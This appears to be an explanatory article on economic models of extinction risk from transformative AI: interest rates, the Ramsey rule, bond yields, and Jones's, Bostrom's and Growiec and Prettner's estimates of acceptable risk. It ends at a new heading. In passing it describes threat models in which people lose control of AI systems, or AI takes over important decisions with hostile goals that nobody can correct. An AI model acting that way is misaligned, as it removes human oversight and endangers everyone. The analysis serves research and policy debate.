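# Economic models of existential risk from transformative AI: interest rates, growth and the value of averting catastrophe

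## The economics that the models share

Economic models of existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) treat the technology as a source of both faster economic growth and possible human extinction. Economists use some of these models to work out how much danger a society should accept in return for higher living standards, how fast it should adopt AI, and how much it should spend on making AI safe. They use others to infer investors' beliefs about AI from market prices. If investors expected AI to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, they would have less reason to save, which ought to raise long-term interest rates.

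The literature is recent but relies mostly on older economic methods. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) applies to AI the methods economists use to value lives. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) does the same with the textbook theory of interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a more recent debate among Federal Reserve policymakers about how AI will affect the general level of interest rates.

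### Growth and danger from one source

The philanthropic grantmaker Holden Karnofsky informally defined "transformative AI" in 2016 as AI whose effect on the human trajectory is at least as profound as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Chow and colleagues count aligned AI as transformative once it pushes the growth of world output above 30% a year, a threshold they call a rough approximation. An economy growing at that rate doubles in under three years, compared with 35 years at 2% growth. They call AI "aligned" if it pursues the goals people meant it to pursue, and define unaligned AI as technology that causes human extinction. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, set no threshold. They use the term for AI with a large and sustained impact on living standards, particularly through consumption or existential risk.

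Existential risk, in its wider sense, includes any loss as permanent as extinction, such as a world in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Most of the economic models cover only extinction, which is far easier to express mathematically. They represent the risk as a hazard δ, the probability per year that humanity goes extinct, given that it has survived so far.

In these models, the same technology supplies both the growth and the hazard. Long-run growth comes from new ideas, and until now people have had to find them. US income per person has grown at about 2% a year for some 150 years. Jones estimates that, in a standard growth model, reaching 10% would require the research workforce to grow at least five times faster. No human population could manage that, but software might. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, imagines billions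 of virtual research assistants, each running a hundred times faster than a person. The same lecture describes two routes to catastrophe. Someone malicious could use an advanced system to design a virus deadlier than Ebola that shows no symptoms for three months, or people could lose control of systems more capable than they are. Both routes need roughly the abilities that would transform medicine and engineering. Jones concludes that the benefits and dangers are correlated, so AI seems most likely to be lethal in the world where it raises living standards most.

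The assumption that AI will speed up growth is open to doubt. Jones himself points out that automation has gone on for 150 years, through electricity, engines and semiconductors, without lifting growth above 2%. If some essential tasks stay hard to automate, they hold back everything that depends on them.

### Utility and its curvature

To weigh money against survival, economists need a scale on which both appear. They use a utility function, which assigns a number to how well off a person is at each level of consumption c. The usual one is

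u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

The constant ū sets how good it is to be alive at all. The curvature parameter γ determines how quickly extra consumption loses value. One more unit of consumption adds c^(−γ) to utility, so each doubling of consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by half if γ = 1 and by three quarters if γ = 2.

Curvature also measures dislike of risk, so economists also call γ relative risk aversion. Consider a coin flip that would permanently either double a person's consumption or cut it. With γ = 1, she will accept a possible cut of up to one half. With γ = 2, she will accept at most a third, and with γ = 3, about a quarter. In the standard function, γ also determines how much people mind uneven consumption over time, although this is psychologically different from disliking risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of AI scenarios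 that uses this function, lists γ's dual role among its limitations and reports results "extremely sensitive" to the value chosen. The evidence leaves that value uncertain. Chow and colleagues give a usual range of 0.2 to 2 for the inverse of γ, which measures willingness to shift consumption through time. This puts γ anywhere between 0.5 and 5.

### What a year of life is worth

The constant ū also needs a value, which economists infer from how much money people accept in return for small risks of death. Suppose that 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,000 to take a job with an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of death. Together they receive $10 million, and on average one of them dies. Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life. The name is misleading because the figure scales up trades that people make over tiny probabilities and doesn't put a price on any known person's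 life.

Jones uses $10 million for a 40-year-old American with about 40 years left, which comes to $250,000 per year of life. Consumption per person in the United States is around $40,000. A year of being alive is therefore worth about six years' consumption, and ū has to take whatever value makes the utility function agree. Measure consumption so that today's level equals 1, and set the utility of death at zero. Then ū is 6 when γ = 1 and 7 when γ = 2. (Without the constant, any γ above 1 would make utility negative at every level of consumption, and the richest life would rank below death.)

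With these numbers in place, the difference between unbounded and bounded utility is easy to see.

| Consumption (today = 1) | Utility if γ = 1 | Utility if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.50 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.90 |
| 100 | 10.61 | 6.99 |
| Without limit | Without limit | 7.00 |

In the γ = 1 column, utility rises slowly but without limit, so a rich enough future can outweigh almost any loss. In the γ = 2 column, it never exceeds 7. An ordinary life already provides six units, so even infinite wealth would add only one more, and the first doubling of wealth would provide half of that. Utility has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1. How much extinction risk faster growth could justify depends largely on which column is closer to the truth.

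Life also becomes more valuable relative to goods as people get richer. If consumption doubles, the value of a year of life rises from 6 years' consumption to 6.7 when γ = 1, and to 13 when γ = 2. With γ = 2, a society that is already rich would therefore lose much more in a catastrophe and gain little from consuming more.

The method has weak points when applied to extinction. In his lecture, Jones uses simple multiplication to value avoiding a 1% chance of death at $100,000 to the person at risk, which is more than a year's output per person. The same multiplication values avoiding a 50% chance of death at $5 million, but presumably few people would accept that risk for that sum, because how people behave towards tiny risks is a poor guide to how they value large ones. The figure also covers only what people would pay for their own survival, leaving out people not yet born and whatever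 is lost when everybody dies together rather than one by one.

### The Ramsey rule

The interest rate enters the models through saving. Suppose a person consumes c this year and expects to consume c(1 + g) next year, where g is the growth rate of consumption. If she saves a dollar at a real (after-inflation) interest rate r, she will have 1 + r dollars' worth of goods next year.

Saving the dollar costs her its utility today, c^(−γ). Against this she sets the 1 + r dollars next year, which she marks down for several reasons. She is impatient, and so divides next year's utility by 1 + ρ, where ρ is her pure time preference, the rate at which she discounts wellbeing merely because it is later. With probability δ she will not be there to spend the money. And since she will be richer, each dollar will do less for her, by a factor of (1 + g)^(−γ). She has no reason to change her saving when the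 cost and the benefit are equal:

1 = (1 + r) × (1 − δ) × (1 + g)^(−γ) ÷ (1 + ρ).

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that log(1 + x) is close to x when x is small, gives

r = ρ + δ + γg.

This is the Ramsey rule, named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who studied optimal saving in the 1920s. The rule is exact, even for large g, if all the rates compound continuously. It describes a whole economy because every loan needs a lender. When everyone expects to be rich, everyone wants to borrow against the future and nobody wants to lend, so r has to rise until enough people are willing to delay spending. Economists call the underlying motive consumption smoothing.

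In this rule, an extinction hazard has the same effect as impatience. At a constant yearly hazard δ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−δt), and an impatient person gives utility t years away a weight of e^(−ρt). The product is e^(−(ρ+δ)t), which depends only on the sum ρ+δ. Someone with 2% impatience who expects no extinction risk therefore saves as much as someone with 1% impatience who expects a 1% yearly hazard, and interest rates could not be used to distinguish them. Chow and colleagues include the hazard in ρ when they write the rule down.

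The economist Menahem Yaari worked out the individual's version in a 1965 study of saving under an uncertain lifetime. He also showed that if a person has no heirs to provide for, a fairly priced annuity cancels the effect of mortality on her plans, because it pays survivors extra from the shares that the dead forfeit. Annuities cannot offset the risk of extinction, because there would be no survivors to collect. People also keep saving despite their own mortality because they can leave bonds to their children, and extinction would rule that out too. The step from personal mortality to δ therefore holds better for extinction than for the ordinary deaths that the theory began with.

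The equivalence stops at saving, though. A society can pay to lower δ, whereas ρ is a matter of taste.

With ρ = 1%, γ = 1, g = 2% and no extinction hazard, the rule gives r = 3%. Adding a hazard of 1% a year raises r to 4%. If growth instead jumps to 30%, with no hazard, r is 31%, the same figure that Chow and colleagues obtain with these values of ρ and γ. With γ = 2, the three rates are 5%, 6% and 61%, because γ multiplies growth but not the hazard. For extinction risk to raise r to 31% with growth still at 2% and γ = 1, the hazard would have to be 28% a year, which would give humanity less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving a decade.

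### Uncertain growth

So far the person knows how fast her consumption will grow. If she does not, she saves something extra as a precaution, because a dollar is worth more in a bad year than in a good one and the bad years therefore weigh more heavily in her plans. When the logarithm of consumption growth follows a bell curve with mean g and variance σ², the rule becomes

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ².

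Here g is mean log growth. Extra variance at an unchanged g slightly raises average consumption, so a formula that uses ordinary average growth instead must subtract a larger term, ½γ(1 + γ)σ².

In normal times the new term is negligible. With σ at 2% and γ = 2, it lowers the interest rate by 0.08 of a percentage point. AI could change that because it widens the range of possible futures as well as raising their average. With γ still at 2, an extra percentage point of mean growth raises the interest rate by two points, but a rise in σ from 2% to about 10% cancels that increase. Chow and colleagues state more generally that news must raise the interest rate if it raises future consumption in some possible worlds and lowers it in none, but can move the rate either way if it makes some worlds richer and others poorer.

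### From the rule to bond prices

Testing the rule requires measuring the real interest rate, r. An ordinary government bond promises a fixed number of dollars, so its real yield depends on expected inflation, which has to be estimated. Since 1997 the US Treasury has also sold Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield is close to a directly observed real interest rate. The yield is distorted because investors want compensation for uncertainty about future rates, TIPS are harder to trade than ordinary Treasuries, and a floor protects their holders if prices fall. Chow and colleagues judge these distortions to be fairly small. In the simple model, a ten-year yield reflects average growth and average hazard over those ten years, so a catastrophe expected in year fifteen does not affect it.

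The general theory of asset prices restates all this using the stochastic discount factor, which gives the value today of one unit of consumption in each possible future. An asset's price is the probability-weighted average, across futures, of its payoff multiplied by the discount factor. A safe bond pays one unit in every future, so, as Andrews and Farboodi explain, its price is the average discount factor, and its yield rises when that average falls. Shares are harder to interpret because their prices also depend on expected profits.

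For the person in the examples above, the discount factor is large in futures where she is poor and small in futures where she is rich. The table uses ρ = 1%, γ = 1 and a ten-year horizon. The last column assumes a 90% chance of ordinary 2% growth and a 10% chance of the other future in each row.

| Situation in ten years | Value today of one unit there | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth of 2% a year | 0.74 | 3.0% (if certain) |
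| Boom, growth of 30% a year | 0.05 | 4.0% |
| Disaster that halves consumption | 1.81 | 1.7% |
| Extinction | 0 | 4.1% |

An extra dollar is worth almost nothing in an AI boom, because everyone already has plenty, and nothing after extinction, because nobody is left to spend it. A 10% chance of either would therefore raise bond yields in nearly the same way. Andrews and Farboodi note that in the extreme case of a post-scarcity economy, where people can consume as much as they like, the discount factor could also be zero. A safe payment is very valuable after a disaster that leaves people alive but poor, so fear of such a disaster makes people save more and lowers yields. The term "catastrophic risk" is too loose here because it covers both extinction, the risk of which raises safe interest rates, and impoverishment, the risk of which lowers them.

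In the boom row, a one-in-ten chance of 30% growth raises average log growth to 4.8%. The Ramsey rule without its precautionary term would then give a yield of 5.8%, but the correct yield is 4.0%, because the bond's price depends mostly on the nine in ten cases where nothing unusual happens.

### What experts expect for g and δ

No one can measure either input in advance, so the models rely on surveys. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent survey on growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it collected forecasts for the US economy from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a proven record of accuracy, and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave an overall forecast and one for a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.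 The table shows median forecasts of yearly growth in gross domestic product (GDP) for the late 2040s. The brackets show the medians of respondents' 10th and 90th percentile estimates.

| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

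No group's median growth forecast is close to 30%, even assuming that machines outdo people at most things. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. If they became certain of it, their median growth forecast would rise by about one percentage point, and under the Ramsey rule the interest rate would rise by about γ percentage points.

Some AI experts forecast growth well above 10%, which the medians do not reflect. Karger and colleagues capped the distributions at 10% when they pooled the answers, so the pooled figures cannot show how likely anyone thinks 30% growth is. Published research varies just as widely. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, and a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that gives roughly even odds to explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly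 substitute for human labour. Among the experts surveyed, most of the disagreement about the long run was over what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how capable AI would become.

For extinction, the numbers come from other people and are much less reliable. The most cited survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, put several versions of the question to 2,778 AI researchers. One asked for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. A model that gives every respondent equal weight should use the mean, because the overall chance of survival is then the simple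 average of the chances respondents gave. Using the mean instead of the median roughly triples the risk.

There are reasons to distrust both figures. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take part, but he declined. He told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, finds that wording strongly affects the results of such surveys and suggests that people optimistic about AI's potential may be more likely to answer. The choice of respondents certainly matters. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a slightly altered version of the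 question beforehand, the mean answer was 50.5%.

Newer figures often measure something other than extinction. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports an assessment for the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which more than 270 experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years if safeguards do not improve. They defined catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, but this is one person's estimate.

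These answers have to be converted into an annual hazard rate, δ. Hubinger's 10% over ten years is a hazard of about 1% a year, which adds one percentage point to a ten-year real yield. The 2023 question specified no date. If the risk is spread evenly over thirty years, an arbitrary choice, the median answer implies a hazard of 0.17% a year and the mean 0.59%, or 17 and 59 basis points on the interest rate (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point). Spread over a century, the median adds only 5 basis points, too little to distinguish from ordinary movements in the bond market. Part of the probability also covers disempowerment, after which people might still be alive but poor, and would value a safe bond highly.

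## How much extinction risk faster growth could justify

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) models a society that can switch AI on and off. Each year with AI on brings fast growth and some chance of extinction, and Jones calculates how long the society should leave it on. Researchers have since extended or disputed his model in several estimates of acceptable extinction risk.

### The stopping rule

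If AI runs for T years, consumption per person grows from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. A planner who wants the greatest total wellbeing chooses T, humanity either survives or doesn't, and the survivors consume the same amount c every year from then on. Expected welfare is

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)) × N/ρ,

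where N is the number of people, and dividing by ρ adds up all future years with a discount for impatience. The factor N/ρ scales gains and losses equally, so neither population size nor impatience affects the best choice of T.

An extra year of AI costs the planner δ × u(c), the chance of losing everything times what there is to lose. It gains her g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. She should keep going while the gain is larger and stop when

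u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ.

The left-hand side, v, is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 in the United States today.

Jones applies the rule with g = 10%, so an extra year of AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% in every later year. If δ = 1%, that extra year also brings a 1% chance of extinction, which would eliminate all those later years. At today's living standards, a year of life is worth six times its consumption, so the expected loss is equivalent to 6% of consumption in each later year. The gain is larger, so the planner switches AI on. If δ = 2%, the loss is 12% and the planner never starts. The gain and loss are equal at an extinction risk of 1.67% a year.

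The planner eventually stops because growth makes life more valuable. With δ = 1%, she stops when v has risen from 6 to 10. If utility is logarithmic (γ = 1) and today's consumption equals 1, then v = 6 + log c, so log c has to reach 4. That requires a 55-fold rise in consumption. For comparison, US output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. A 55-fold rise takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

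If γ = 2, then v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today. Jones's results for δ = 1% are:

| γ | Years of AI | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2.4% |

Jones calls his two hazard rates "completely made up", but realistic guesses fall on both sides of the break-even point. The mean answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers implies a hazard of 0.59% a year if the risk is spread over thirty years, and about 1.8% a year if it is spread over ten. The planner starts at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

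### Why so much depends on γ

The break-even hazard of 1.67% is the same for every γ because Jones calibrates each version of the utility function so that v = 6 today. Curvature matters only once people get richer. Then v rises with the logarithm of consumption when γ = 1, in proportion to consumption when γ = 2, and roughly with its square when γ = 3, so a planner with a high γ soon stops accepting the risk in exchange for faster growth.

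If growth under AI is 30% a year instead of 10%, with δ still at 1%, the planner with γ = 1 runs AI for 80 years and accepts a 55% chance of extinction. The planner with γ = 2 runs it for five years and accepts a 4.8% chance, barely more than at 10% growth. No combination of g and δ would lead the planner with γ = 2 to accept a total risk above 5.4%, and with γ = 3 the limit is 2.9%.

With γ = 1, the limit is 63%. The planner approaches it as AI becomes safer, because she responds to a lower yearly hazard by running AI for so much longer that the total risk of extinction rises.

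At the intermediate value γ = 1.5, with g = 10% and δ = 1%, AI runs for about eight years at a total risk of 7.8%. Empirical estimates of γ range widely enough to include the values that produce both the 33% and the 2.4% risks in the table.

### A single gamble, with longer lives as part of the prize

Jones's second model replaces the yearly hazard with a single gamble. Society either adopts AI permanently or never does, and adoption carries a one-off probability p of killing everyone immediately. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The planner adds up the utility of everyone alive at every date. She adopts AI if (1 − p) times total welfare with AI exceeds total welfare without it, so the largest acceptable risk is

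p* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI).

With γ = 2, a person's utility after t years of growth is 7 − e^(−gt). Jones's assumptions about impatience, births and deaths give a discount rate of 2%, so total welfare per person alive today is 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g). This is 325 with 2% growth and 341.7 with 10% growth. The acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. If AI brought a singularity, meaning here that consumption immediately became infinite, welfare would be 350 and the acceptable risk 7.1%.

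Jones also considers AI that halves the death rate to 0.5% a year, which in this model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. His acceptable risks are:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Singularity | Singularity, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 1 or less, a singularity is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing and treats it as a reason to prefer higher values of γ. When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth is worth only slightly more than 10% growth, but longer lives greatly increase the risk worth taking.

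Extra consumption has diminishing marginal utility, whereas an extra year of life adds a full year's utility. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future a third more valuable. A planner would accept about a 25% risk of extinction for a gain of that size. With γ = 2, she would accept a 26% risk if AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2%, and raising growth to 10% would add only three percentage points.

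Part of the gain comes from additional people, because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster for ever. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a pseudonymous blog post by harsimony (2024), AI also raises population growth, and the acceptable risk ranges from 8% to 52% depending on how the planner values a larger population. The basic result doesn't require extra people, though. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a post extending Jones's work, reaches almost the same number from individual lives. Someone who discounts her own future at 1% a year would accept a risk of up to 25% to double her life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

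A more serious difficulty is that the exchange only works if ordinary deaths and extinction are interchangeable. Jones's planner treats 10% of people dying and a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent, since each person faces the same danger either way. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the second is worse. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner offer an evolutionary reason. Families can survive the death of one member by having children, but they cannot survive everyone dying at once, so natural selection should favour greater caution about shared risks. If extinction involved an additional loss as large as all the welfare in the world without AI, the acceptable risk with γ = 2, 10% growth and halved deaths would fall from 29% to 17%, which is still far above the 4.9% that growth alone can justify.

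The results also depend on how much the planner cares about the distant future. For the singularity with γ = 2, Jones lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points. If AI leaves mortality unchanged, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3%, because extinction now destroys more value. If AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. The discount rate with AI is then only 0.05%, which makes the long-lived future extremely valuable and the acceptable risk very sensitive to small changes in ρ.

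The low cutoffs for growth alone depend on a fixed ceiling on utility. Houlden relays an objection from the economist Philip Trammell that new products may raise this ceiling, since even immensely rich people a thousand years ago could not buy antibiotics or a telephone. If AI brought a singularity and also raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the planner with γ = 2 would accept a 19% risk instead of 7%, even with no change in death rates. Nobody knows how far new goods raise the ceiling, because the usual estimates of γ come from choices among goods that already exist.

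### Growth without AI, and pauses

In Jones's first model, the economy stops growing when AI is switched off, so the planner must choose between AI and stagnation. Houlden instead assumes the economy then grows at 2% a year, and spreads the extinction risk over the years AI runs. With g = 10%, δ = 1% and γ just above 1, the optimal time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15.

If utility is exactly logarithmic and growth without AI is g₀, the stopping rule becomes

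v = (g − g₀)/δ − g₀/ρ.

The benefit of AI now includes only the growth it adds. The last term appears because extinction would also destroy the growth that would have happened without AI, and this loss matters more to a patient planner. With ρ = 4%, she stops when v reaches 7.5, after 15 years and a total extinction risk of 14%. With ρ = 2%, she stops after ten years, and with ρ = 1%, she never starts. If γ = 2, she starts only if ρ is above 7%.

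Jones's one-in-three chance of extinction therefore depends on assuming stagnation as well as low curvature. Houlden finds that correcting the stagnation assumption has only a modest effect when growth under AI is 30%, because losing 2% growth then makes little difference to the comparison.

Houlden also asks whether society should wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose a six-month pause would cut the yearly hazard from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, and that AI would then deliver 30% growth. The pause delays this growth but lets society run AI for longer afterwards. It raises welfare only if γ is low and either the planner is patient or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. In the best case the discounted value of the future rises by 3.27%, while in others it falls by up to about 0.4%. A high γ makes the pause less attractive partly because society then runs AI for only a few years,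 which leaves little time to benefit from the lower hazard.

A further exercise let the planner choose the length of the pause, and the original post concluded that most cases justified no pause at all. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which had stopped at a local optimum and missed better solutions. Using the corrected code, he identifies cases where some pause is optimal. The original conclusion is unreliable, but the correction doesn't affect the six-month calculation or the results on growth without AI. All of these exercises assume that risk falls simply because time passes, whereas Houlden notes that a real pause would have to come with investment in safety research.

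### Why other economists accept far less risk

Growiec (2024), in *Existential risk from transformative AI*, describes AI as a filter that civilisation will probably reach within one to four decades, after which it will either grow much faster or vanish. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, extinction requires transformative AI to arrive, take over the important decisions and have goals that conflict with human survival, either from the start or later, when circumstances change and nobody can correct it. If each of these four events has a 50% chance, the probability of doom is 19%.

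Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept almost no extinction risk in exchange for faster growth. They compare 30% growth after an AI takeover with 1.75% growth without one, using a discount rate ρ of 3%. With their preferred γ of 1.5, the planner accepts at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction (misprinted as 0.0028% in one passage). If extinction would come 50 years after the takeover, she accepts about a 1.2% chance, because discounting over 50 years shrinks the loss to 22% of its original size. If extinction is certain at a known date, she accepts AI only if that date is at least 196 years away. If the hazard keeps growing with the logarithm of consumption, she never accepts AI.

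With γ = 2, the acceptable chance of immediate extinction falls to about 0.001%. Jones's figure for the same γ is 4.9%, more than 4,000 times higher, even though AI delivers only 10% growth in his model. The difference comes mainly from how the models value life. Jones fits his utility function to a value of life of six years' consumption, while Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum subsistence level. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, so utility can rise very little further when γ is above 1.

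The fourth column below shows the value of a year of life that this choice implies. The last column resets that value to six years' consumption and changes nothing else.

| γ | Acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction | Implied value of a year of life | Acceptable risk if a year is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 42 years | 11 years' consumption | 59% |
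| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years | 430 years' consumption | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years | 47,000 years' consumption | 8% |

At US consumption of $40,000 a year, valuing a year of life at 430 years' consumption makes it worth about $17 million, and valuing it at 47,000 years' consumption makes it worth nearly $1.9 billion. Jones's figure for a year of life is $250,000. Choices about dangerous jobs do not support the larger amounts, so ordinary risk aversion does not imply that only "almost" completely safe AI is acceptable. That conclusion would need a separate argument that extinction is far worse than the sum of individual deaths. This may well be true, but the paper's calculations assume it is not.

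The two economists also reply to Jones's point about longer lives. They write that AI might reduce other threats to humanity, but that those threats are tiny compared with the danger from AI itself, since humanity would survive for hundreds of thousands of years if natural disasters were the only threat. They are comparing extinction risks with each other. In Jones's model, 1% of people die of ordinary causes every year, and his gain comes from preventing those deaths, so the rarity of asteroids and supervolcanoes doesn't affect it.

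### Counting only people now alive

The case for accepting risk in exchange for longer lives is strongest if only existing people count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adopts that standard and compares superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. He supposes that superintelligent medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching immediately then increases expected lifespan if

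(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, if the chance of universal death is below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff would still be 33%.

This calculation doesn't involve consumption, so the usual argument about γ doesn't apply. Bostrom allows that additional years of life may lose value too, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He uses a curvature of 0.26 for life-years, taken from health economics. At that value, a life 35 times as long is about 14 times as good, which still justifies a 93% risk if the future isn't discounted.

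The discount rate makes more difference. At 3%, the cutoff falls from 97% to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are too far away to count for much. In Jones's model, the acceptable risk is similar, about 50% when γ = 2, if AI cuts deaths to 0.07% a year. The extreme figures therefore require both a very large reduction in mortality and people who value distant years of their lives as much as the next one.

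Waiting may make AI safer, so delaying launch can be better than launching now even when the cutoff is high. In the case without discounting, about 2.5% of existing people die during each year of delay. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining danger every year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to roughly 19%. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the wait is 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50%, and eight months if it starts at 20%. If safety work halves the danger every year, the wait from 50% is 3.9 years, and the risk at launch is about 3%.

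Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once the dangerous system exists and researchers can study it directly. In many of his scenarios, it is therefore best to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using the system widely. This recommendation depends on someone being able to enforce the pause when competition is likely to be fiercest, and Bostrom warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

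Bostrom's argument also assumes that the longer lives require superintelligence. If narrower AI or ordinary research produced effective anti-ageing treatments first, a much longer wait for superintelligence could be justified. He accepts this, and thinks such treatments are more likely to come first if superintelligence is still several decades away.

The decision to count only existing people has drawn the strongest criticism. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that people also want happy lives for their children and do not want the world to end. The reply conceded that concern for children favours waiting, but pointed out that concern for ageing parents favours speed. Another reply argued that voters and governments usually count even fewer people, since they care little about foreigners or the unborn. That describes politics fairly, but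 it doesn't make counting only existing people a good standard for a decision that would affect everyone. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the paper as a case for speeding up AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom presents his standard as one among several and leaves out the value of future generations. Including it could reverse the answer.

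### When some people gain and everyone bears the risk

All these planners treat people as roughly alike and assume that everyone shares in the growth. Jones points out that even if everyone's consumption grew at the same rate, rich and poor would disagree about how much risk to accept from AI. With γ = 2, an American with half the average consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, and would accept an extinction risk of up to 4% a year in return for 10% growth. An American with twice the average consumption values it at 13 years of their own consumption, and would accept a risk of at most just under 0.8% a year for the same growth.

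The utility function is unusable for the very poor. Jones notes that US living standards are about 50 times those of the least developed countries. With γ = 2, anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the US average, or about $5,700 a year, has negative utility, which implies that their life is worse than death. Logarithmic utility avoids this, and under it someone at a fiftieth of the US average would accept a hazard of up to 4.8% a year. Poorer people may well have more reason to gamble on growth, but we can't determine how much risk they would take from a function fitted to average Americans. Growiec (2024) raises the related question of whether efforts to reduce existential risk are fair to today's poor.

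The preferred launch time also depends on a person's age. In Bostrom's example where safety work removes a tenth of the danger each year, someone with ten years left to live would want to launch once the risk had fallen to about 48%, while someone with 60 years left would wait until it reached 13%. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch.

All sides in these disagreements assume that everyone would benefit if AI went well. Someone who would gain neither consumption nor a longer life should accept no risk. If one country with 4% of the world's people ran AI and kept all the growth, and living standards started out equal everywhere, a government that counted only its own citizens would go ahead at any hazard below 1.67% a year. A planner who counted everyone would require a hazard below 0.07%, because 25 times as many people would bear the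 danger as would enjoy the growth. If the gains went to people who were already rich, the acceptable hazard would be lower still, since extra consumption does less for them.

Sharing the proceeds or spreading any medical advances worldwide would narrow this gap. The acceptable level of risk therefore depends partly on who owns AI and how governments tax it.

*The Economics of p(doom)* notes that the decision to build AI will probably fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose behaviour suggests they fear existential risk unusually little. Their wealth alone should make them cautious. With γ = 2, someone who consumes ten times the US average would accept a 1% hazard only if her own consumption grew by 69% a year. If they go ahead anyway, they may have a much lower γ, expect less danger, or want something other than consumption, such as power or a longer life. With γ =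 0.7 and 30% growth, the paper's planner would build AI at any risk short of certain extinction.

Competition could lead even a cautious person to make the same choice. A company that expects a rival to build an equally dangerous system anyway will weigh its own gains only against the risk it adds, which may be close to zero. Every company can reason this way even when the total risk is far above what any of them would accept if it were deciding alone.

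## Whether faster growth raises or lowers total risk

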